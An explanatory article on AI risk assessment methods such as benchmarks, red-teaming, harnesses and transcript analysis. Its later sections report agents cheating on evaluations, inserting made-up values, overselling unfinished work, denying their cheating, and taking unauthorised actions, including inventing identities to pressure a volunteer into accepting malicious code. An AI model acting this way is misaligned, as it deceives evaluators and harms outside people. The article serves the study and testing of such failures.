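# Beyond benchmarks: red-teaming, alignment evaluations and use-case evaluations in AI risk assessment

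## What an AI risk assessment asks and the kinds of test it uses

An AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could do in a given use, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers carry out these assessments before they release a model, and companies and public bodies do so when they want to use one. Most recent work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software on a person's behalf.

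Assessors have to test language models because they cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that training adjusts billions or trillions of internal values to fit the data, and that developers do not fully understand the resulting logic. The usual first test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run the same way on many models to compare their scores. Benchmark scores leave much about a model's risk unknown, so assessors also use other kinds of test.

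### Risk as likelihood and severity

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define risk similarly. NIST also counts good outcomes among the consequences of an event, but a safety assessment concentrates on the harmful ones.

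A hazard is something that could cause harm. To get from a hazard to a risk, an assessor rates how severe the harm could be and, separately, how likely it is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose text encodes bias for or against some groups. The severity in that example is critical, because incitement or discrimination might injure several people. Touzet and colleagues reason in the same way about abilities. A model's skill at breaking into computers, for example, is a source of risk, and a score for that skill is one of the inputs an assessor needs to estimate the risk.

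Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, a fault known as hallucination, and the form it takes depends on how the model is deployed. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes this fault in several settings. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system that can act may issue a wrong refund.

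Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, one in 1,000 states a refund rule that does not exist, and each false rule that reaches a customer leads to $30 in compensation. If employees review every draft and catch nine in ten of these errors, a false rule reaches a customer about once every ten days, and the expected loss is $3 a day. If the chatbot answers customers directly, the expected loss rises to $30 a day. If the shop also adds a tool that lets the chatbot pay refunds, and the average mistaken payment is $200, the expected loss is $200 a day. The model and its error rate are the same in all three cases. On a clinic's helpline, the same error rate could mean one false statement a day about a medicine, and money would not be the right measure of the harm.

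The calculations above multiply likelihood by harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and infers that risk is not a fixed property of a model considered alone. But an expected value doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A loss of $30 every day and a daily one-in-1,000 chance of losing $30,000 have the same expected value, yet a small shop might survive the first and go bankrupt from the second. This is a good reason to report likelihood and severity separately, as the UK's National Risk Register does by plotting them on the two axes of a grid.

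The amount of error people will accept also depends on the setting. In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, describes a pilot that matched the deployers of 17 AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot found a lower tolerance for error in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot. Developers often cannot judge how much error is acceptable for their customers, because they do not know how the customers will use the model. NIST also notes that a company deploying someone else's model may not recognise that its own use brings risks the developer did not foresee.

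### Models and systems

In the shop example, the model stayed the same while the system around it changed. A model is the program that turns an input into an output. A system is the working product, which includes the model, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a retrieval component that looks up documents and passes them to the model, tools the model can use to act, and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Users matter too, because what they ask for and how much they trust the answers affect what happens.

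AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, is a system in this sense because it holds conversations over several turns and retrieves information for its answers. *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports, as the main lesson from testing it, that a real application needs testing techniques specific to its context, with realistic and varied test data. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), this is because system prompts, retrieval and filters all significantly influence an application's safety, while most safety testing looks at the model without them.

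Assessors differ on which version of a system to test. Singapore AISI recommends copying production conditions as closely as possible, including the filters, the connected tools and any memory of past conversations. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, proposed a broader approach in its reply to a request for information that NIST issued in December 2023. It suggested testing a system with everything it could realistically be given, such as web search, and taking account of how many people, and what sorts of people, could gain access. Singapore AISI's advice suits a shop that has already decided what its chatbot will do. A developer whose model will be built into thousands of other products has more reason to follow Apollo Research, because it cannot know how the model will be set up in each one.

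### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when it could do otherwise. Unless the software prevents it, a chatbot with a payment tool has the capability to pay out more than the shop allows. Its propensity to do so might be one conversation in ten when a customer pleads, or one in a million.

Apollo Research defines propensity similarly, as the likelihood that a capability will appear across different scenarios. It treats alignment as a propensity, the degree to which a system tends to act as people intend. Bengio and colleagues likewise define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its abilities in ways that go against what people intend or value.

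Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on where the harm would come from. When a person sets out to misuse a model, that person supplies the intention, so the assessor mainly needs to know what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. When the harm would come from the model's own conduct, the assessor also needs to estimate how often the model would act that way, since a dangerous ability that it never uses does no damage. Capability still limits what harm is possible. For example, a chatbot with no access to payments cannot issue a wrong refund, whatever its propensities.

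### Threat models and construct validity

Before choosing a test, an assessor needs a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. For the shop, one threat model might be that a customer discovers the chatbot gives in to pressure and tells it that an employee promised a full refund. The chatbot accepts the claim without checking the order and calls the payment tool. Nobody reviews payments under $100. The customer tells other people about the trick, and the shop loses money until someone checks the accounts.

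Evaluators can measure something at each step, such as how often the chatbot accepts a false claim or how quickly employees notice the payments. The steps also show where a simple fix would stop the fraud. For example, a tool that blocks any payment without a matching order would stop it even if the chatbot still accepted false claims.

Touzet and colleagues use the term "threat modeling" only for cases with an adversary who intends harm. In the broader sense, a threat model can also cover harm that no one intends, such as when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for a return and the customer relies on it.

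Apollo Research warns that evaluators who skip this step risk measuring the wrong property. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office. They argue that only some effects of a model's outputs are harmful, so an evaluation is informative about a risk only if it considers how the model could lead to the harm.

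An assessor can also choose the right property but build a test that measures something else. A construct is the abstract ability or form of knowledge that researchers want to measure; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the ability to do maths as an example. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. Apollo Research gives the example of testing a model's response to violent language, which often carries negative sentiment. If every violent passage in the test is also gloomy or angry, the result may reflect the model's response to the mood rather than the violence. The remedy is to include violent passages without negative sentiment.

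The shop could make a similar mistake if it tested whether its chatbot invents policies by asking it 100 questions copied from the shop's own help page. A high score would mostly show that the retrieval component finds ready-made answers. The chatbot is more likely to invent a policy when the documents contain no answer, and the test has no such questions.

A related property is external validity, which means that results from test conditions also hold in real ones. A test can measure the right behaviour but lack external validity if its setting is so artificial that the results do not carry over to actual customers.

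### The kinds of test

| Kind of test | Question | What the assessor observes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the model score on the same tasks as other models? | Scores on fixed tasks under a fixed rule |
| Reading of transcripts | What did the model do, step by step, and why did it pass or fail? | Records of prompts, answers, written reasoning and tool use |
| Red-teaming | Can someone make the system fail or cause harm? | The results of deliberate attacks by people or programs |
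| Alignment evaluation | What does the model tend to do when it has a choice? | How often it deceives, cheats or exceeds its permissions |
| Use-case evaluation | Is the whole system safe and adequate for this use? | The system at work on the intended tasks, with the intended users and conditions |

These kinds of test overlap in practice. All the other tests produce transcripts, and reading them can reveal causes of a result that can't be seen in a total score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and regional bodies, lists misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals among the things to look for. A use-case evaluation may include a field test, in which ordinary people use the system for realistic tasks. It may also include an uplift trial,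 which compares how well people do a task with and without the system.

In a pilot by NIST (2025), the same application received very different risk scores depending on the test. NIST gave a meal planner eight fixed prompts, including requests for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease or a nut allergy. Red-teamers then tried to make it produce recipes with prohibited ingredients, while field testers planned meals around their own diets and preferences. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, the meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in the field test. A second application, which was supposed to discuss television series without giving away the plot, scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 on the same three kinds of test. The exact values deserve little weight, because there were few fixed prompts and NIST offers the scores as examples.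 Still, an assessor who had run only the fixed prompts would have worried more about the meal planner than the television guide, although the television guide scored as riskier in the field test.

The methods have separate histories. Benchmarks come from competition in machine learning, where research groups working on problems such as machine translation ran their systems on the same test data and compared the scores. Red-teaming comes from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US armed forces in the early 1960s, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer-security specialists later used the name for authorised attacks on an organisation's own networks, and AI developers then adopted it. Field tests resemble the trials that manufacturers run on new products, and NIST takes its definition of "context" from an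 international standard on usability. Uplift trials are designed like controlled trials in medicine, with access to an AI system as the treatment.

Perhaps because of these mixed origins, different organisations use the same terms differently. Apollo Research calls any systematic measurement of an AI system's properties an evaluation, including red-teaming and benchmarking. It defines red-teaming as demonstrating that a capability exists, regardless of how often it would appear in typical use. Benchmarking, in its definition, estimates how likely a behaviour is over a certain range of inputs. Apollo Research could therefore class a measurement of how often a model lies as benchmarking, while the International Network would call it a propensity evaluation.

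CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI evaluation into benchmarks, red-teaming, custom risk evaluations and evaluations for specific tasks. Custom risk evaluations are a broad group that includes a RAND study of whether language models helped teams plan a biological attack and tests of whether a model can copy itself to a new server. Evaluations for specific tasks range from a legal AI company's systematic testing to one person trying a model on a few emails.

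Even "validity" has two meanings. In NIST's pilot it is a judgement on the product, namely how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use, whereas construct validity is a judgement on the test. NIST does not regard the vocabulary as settled, and it asked the public to comment on its definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

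## What a benchmark score says about risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores as risk indicators because benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat on each new model. Experts use the scores to estimate how likely each step of a harmful scenario is. The paper describes red-teaming and uplift trials as more comprehensive, but these take a lot of work, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Too few real incidents involving AI have been reported so far for statistical analysis.

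Murray and colleagues accept a benchmark only if the best models still score well below the maximum, researchers widely regard it as meaningful, and outside experts confirm that its tasks match the risk scenario. They also prefer a few substantial tasks in a realistic setting to a large number of multiple-choice questions.

Their main example is cyberattacks, where a benchmark measures whether a model can do something. A safety benchmark more often measures how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or gives a biased answer. Its makers write a set of prompts, score each answer by a rule and combine the results into an overall score. Each step loses information about risk.

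### The prompt set

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks to find out which harms they cover. The team searched conference papers and preprints for benchmarks connected with terms such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming". After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 stopped adding new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. Two team members first coded ten items separately and compared their answers to settle what each category meant. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second member checked each one. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

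They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| What the benchmark tests | Number of benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks with preset triggers | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards |
| New forms of risks that researchers already expect | 33 | A program that varies jailbreaks until a new one works |
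| Problems that researchers understand but safety testers overlook | 5 | A model that meets data unlike its training data |
| Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | Several models that start to follow one another like a herd |

The imbalance exists partly because a benchmark needs fixed prompts and a scoring rule, which nobody can write for a failure they haven't imagined. Yu and colleagues still want benchmark makers to search for such failures, for example by having language models generate tests, because failures that testers miss can harm people. An assessor could also leave that search to red-teamers and use benchmarks for known risks.

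Either way, the assessor needs to know what a benchmark leaves out, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state this. Longer conversations are a common omission. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model gets one message and gives one answer, so these benchmarks would not show whether a customer could talk the shop's chatbot into a refund over ten messages.

Even when a harm is well known, the makers of a benchmark have to define it and choose examples. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well they do this. The Oxford-led review covers 445 benchmarks of all kinds from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Twenty-nine experts assessed the benchmarks using a fixed list of questions. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately,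 so its percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from data that happened to be available.

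Data chosen for convenience can give a misleading result even when each question is good. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. The shop's test in the previous section has the same weakness because its questions were copied from the help page.

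### The scoring rule

In 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks, the main or only measure is the share of answers that pass or fail. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot this way. One answer gives a return deadline that is a day too late, and another promises a full refund on anything the customer has ever bought. Each counts as one failure, although the second could cost the shop far more.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the grades in 14 of them, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. For the other 22, developers relied on their own judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason. Without a reason for the grades, a reader cannot tell whether an answer graded 4 is twice as harmful as one graded 2. On finer scales too, a fall in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily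 mean that people suffer half as much harm.

A scoring rule can also count the wrong thing. Many safety benchmarks reward refusals, but a refusal is sometimes a bad answer. A model that refuses to talk to a teenager about self-harm would score well and might leave the teenager without help. Yu and colleagues therefore built a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health that rates answers on five aspects of good support, including how well the model builds trust. These ratings were harder to apply than a count of refusals. A language model did the grading, and an expert who checked 30 of its ratings agreed exactly with 77% of them. Most disagreements occurred when the expert saw an implied meaning.

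Simpler scoring rules avoid much of this trouble. About 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review at least partly used exact matching, which marks an answer correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Any tester who applies this rule to the same answer gets the same result. But 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, and a model can give the right answer in the wrong format and be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately, so that testers can distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

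### The headline score

AIR 2024 is a safety benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests. Yu and colleagues reproduce results in which Claude 3 Opus had an overall refusal rate of 84.4% and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku 82.7%. By that measure Opus is slightly safer, but it did not lead in any of the four categories of request that they list separately. Haiku refused more requests for sexual content (80.6% against 68.8%), more hateful or toxic requests (95.1% against 91.0%) and more requests about violence and extremism (84.8% against 82.8%), and the two models tied on self-harm. Opus must owe its overall lead to other categories, and a company that mainly worries about sexual content would do better with Haiku. The overall rate also doesn't reflect how often real users make each kind of request.

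The difference between 84.4% and 82.7% might also be due to chance. Readers need an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to judge that, and only 16% of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review came with either.

A high average also doesn't guarantee that a model will get the same question right twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper estimates that the same five models would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers, 86% of the time on average.

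Small differences on a single try became large ones on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on all 16 tries. Part of the gap arose because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, on harmless questions, and this alone lowered its stricter score by about 4 points.

If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants, so a tester who tries a single wording could easily miss the failure.

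These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how consistent the testers were.

The threat model determines whether an assessor should use the single-try measure or the stricter one. If 1,000 customers each ask the shop's chatbot one question, the single-try error rate gives the expected number of wrong answers. If one customer can keep rewording a request until the chatbot agrees to a refund, a single failure is enough, so consistency matters more.

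### The set-up behind a score

Testing a model requires surrounding software, called a harness, which gives the model its tasks and controls what it can remember. The harness can change the score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

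The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap, scoring 99.9% on the adapted harness and 62.7% on the standard one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted harness also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort.

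OpenAI had already argued for a different harness in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that testers use the settings of its own products. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see.

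OpenAI's argument holds for risk assessment, even though the company benefits from higher scores. If a tester measures hacking ability with a harness that loses the model's plans, the score will understate what a criminal could do with a better harness.

A common harness is still useful for ranking models, as long as readers compare scores from the same harness, which they often don't do. TNW acknowledges that its own coverage put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one.

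### Rating the benchmarks themselves

Few people who rely on a benchmark have time to check its prompts, scoring and set-up. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, propose a rating for benchmarks, called BenchRisk, that would spare users some of this checking. They read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could lead a user to a wrong conclusion and 196 precautions its makers could take.

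Each of these failures has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Its risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood. A precaution reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion, and the benchmark gets points equal to the drop in risk.

For example, a benchmark becomes less reliable if developers can run it as often as they like, because they can adjust their model until it scores well. This failure has a severity of 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. The industry group MLCommons restricts such runs on its safety benchmark, AILuminate, which cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

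McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. The areas are comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, meaning how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. All 26 benchmarks had a significant weakness in at least one area. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, followed by the private version of the first ARC-AGI benchmark with 61. None of the others scored above 51, and AIR 2024 scored 34. Sixteen benchmarks had no safeguard against defining the task too broadly to cover it properly.

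The ratings depend heavily on judgement. When five of the authors separately rated the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. One of BenchRisk's authors also worked on AILuminate, the top scorer. In future versions, benchmark makers will be able to rate their own work without providing evidence. A high rating only means that the makers took many precautions. McGregor and colleagues did not test whether highly rated benchmarks lead to better decisions about which models to deploy.

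### Saturation, contamination and private test items

Longevity was the weakest area, with 24 of the 26 benchmarks scoring 28 or less. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the aims of academic researchers, who publish their test items so that others can repeat the work. Once online, the items can end up in the data developers use to train new models. This is called contamination, and a contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

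Bean and colleagues note that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It is more likely when a benchmark reuses older material, and 38% of the benchmarks in their review drew on earlier benchmarks or human exams. In one example they discuss, researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly, probably because the models had already seen the original questions. On a safety benchmark, a contaminated model might refuse the published prompts but comply when the same requests are reworded.

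Developers can also exploit a published scoring method. If they have the language model that grades a safety benchmark, they can build it into their product and block every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product would then get a perfect score, even if the grader misjudges some answers.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Either contamination or real progress can cause this. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. For a dangerous ability, a saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound, because the model may be capable of much more than the test requires. On a safety benchmark, a near-perfect score could mean that few failures remain, or that the prompts are too easy to expose them.

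Keeping test items private is a partial remedy for contamination. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. The public questions rank models almost exactly as the full set does, so outsiders can still do rough checks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, report record scores only on private or semi-private tasks. The private version of the first ARC-AGI benchmark scores 52 for longevity on BenchRisk, and the public version scores 9.

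Keeping test items private does not prevent saturation. The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal. The items also do not stay completely private, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, and these can be common. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, they discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. Users of a private benchmark have to trust that its makers were equally careful. Benchmark makers can replace old items with new ones as models improve, but the new scores are then hard to compare with earlier ones.

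## Reading transcripts and interviewing users

Transcripts record what a model did with each question in a test. Whoever runs a private benchmark can read them, even though outsiders can't check the questions. Reading transcripts is a form of qualitative evaluation, which means studying individual cases and describing what happened before counting anything. Qualitative evaluation also includes interviewing and observing a system's users.

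### Choosing and labelling transcripts

Reading a few transcripts at random is a good start, but it won't establish how common a problem is. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more systematic procedure. It was written by people from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several research organisations.

People reading transcripts first decide what question they want to answer, such as whether the test worked as intended, and then choose which transcripts to read. A random sample shows what is typical. They can add transcripts that are likely to contain a problem, such as successes after suspiciously few steps, or runs in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They can also add more conversations of a rare but important type, such as mental-health crises. Any estimate of how common a problem is should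 exclude these extra transcripts, because they would inflate the estimate.

Next, the readers write a codebook, which lists the behaviours to look for, with definitions and examples. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether refusals had lowered the scores of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals with other wording. The team then defined four categories:

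- no refusal
- partial refusal, in which the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, in which it never attempts the task

Some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so the team added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. After such a change, readers need to recheck the transcripts they have already labelled.

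One careful reader can label plain facts, such as whether a tool worked. Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers for matters of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful. Ideally, these readers don't know what result the researchers expect. Each labels the transcripts alone, so that any disagreements are visible.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers label 100 of the shop chatbot's transcripts according to whether it promised something that the shop's policy forbids.

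| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 15 | 5 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 75 |

The readers agree on 90 transcripts. But each of them answers "no" 80% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The chance that both answer "yes" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that both answer "no" is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

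The correction matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose the two readers each flag five of 100 transcripts, but only one transcript is flagged by both. They agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is only 0.16. Serious harms are often rare, so readers can have a high percentage of agreement while disagreeing about nearly all the cases that matter. For more than two readers, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

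The readers then discuss their disagreements, which often come from an unclear definition. They can settle any that remain by majority vote or by the Delphi method, in which each person sees the others' anonymous reasons and can revise their own answer. The report should give the kappa for the labels assigned before this discussion, because afterwards the labels are no longer independent.

A report on transcripts should say how common each behaviour was and describe a typical case. Dubois and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from striking examples. The report should still describe an exceptional case in full if the harm could be severe, as when a chatbot pays out $5,000 by mistake.

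### Cheating, broken tests and unexpected harm

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents based on nine models through nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents came across the official answer online eight times. Not all of these cases were cheating, because GPT-4.1 decided not to use the answer in one of them. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research, an agent that could not get a script to run inserted made-up values instead.

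How often agents cheat successfully depends on the benchmark. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman (2025) of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of transcripts on the hacking benchmark Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark. On the internal benchmark, some agents crashed the server instead of exploiting the particular software flaw they were supposed to target.

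Attempts to cheat are more frequent. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When UK AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

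Transcripts also reveal failures that are not the model's fault. On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in 40% to 56% of failed runs. They also met obstacles in 2% to 28% of successful runs, so an obstacle in a failed run may not have caused the failure. A better way to check is to remove the obstacle and run the benchmark again. The research lab Transluce did this with InterCode, a benchmark whose test environment lacked software that the agent tried to use (*Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, 2025). After Transluce added the software, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%.

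Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. The team read a selection of failed attempts, then measured features such as length and tool use across the full set and searched a subset for the problems it had noticed. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, often submitting an apology as its answer. Its low score on those tasks doesn't show whether it could solve them, and it might do so for a criminal who got round the refusals.

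A correct answer can look wrong because of an error in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions supplied by experts. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made mistakes on several problems, but the experts checked again and found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model was right in all these cases, and after the experts corrected their solutions, its final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, the team also found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and it accepted the different conventions that agents had used.

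A review of an answer key should include some answers that the graders marked correct. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, and it would miss cases where the model and the key share an error.

Reading transcripts can also uncover harms that the scoring rule ignores. Many benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that gives up and one that leaks a customer's credit card details. In a simulation of an airline's customer service, Kapoor and colleagues found an agent that charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another paid a $200 refund when the rules allowed $100. The team had to discard the scores from these runs because the transcripts also revealed that the agent's instructions included examples from the test. The payment errors are still useful evidence for a company like the shop, which wants to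 let a chatbot handle money.

Some harms are first noticed outside the transcripts. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test with open internet access. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions during the test. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic, and staff then used automated searches and expert reading to work out what had happened.

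### Using AI to read transcripts

Agent transcripts can exceed 10,000 words, so evaluators increasingly have a language model apply the codebook. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends starting with an AI reader that flags too much, such as every internet search. People then review the flags and refine the instructions. CAISI's AI readers became more reliable when they also received the intended solution and examples of what not to flag.

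People should check both what the AI reader flags and what it doesn't flag. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts on each of three benchmarks and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, a proportion called precision. They did not measure how many cases the AI reader had missed, because finding those in long transcripts takes much more work.

Suppose an AI reader flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and people confirm 90 of the 100 flags they check. That implies about 180 real cases among the flagged transcripts. If people also read 200 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find two more cases, the AI reader has probably missed about 98 in total. It would then have caught only about 65% of the real cases, despite a precision of 90%. This estimate is rough because, with only two cases in the sample, the true number of misses could plausibly be from about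 12 to 350.

AI readers do better on some behaviours than others. In Dubois and colleagues' refusal study, the AI reader gave the same label as a researcher 99% of the time. In an international exercise that UK AISI took part in, AI readers assessed whether agents had acted safely in several languages. They disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time for one model and 28% for another, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than judging whether a series of actions is safe. An evaluator should therefore repeat the human check for each new behaviour and language.

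Evaluators can also study ordinary use if they have an AI that reads transcripts reliably. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 transcripts of real programming work. Agents seriously oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of the public transcripts but only 0.1% of Transluce's own. A company would do well to check its own transcripts before relying on either figure.

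### Interviews, observation and expert judgement

A transcript shows what the chatbot told a customer, but not what the customer did next. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system's output as only the first step towards an effect on people. Assessors also need to know whether anyone will see the output, how they will understand it, whether they will act on it and what will happen as a result.

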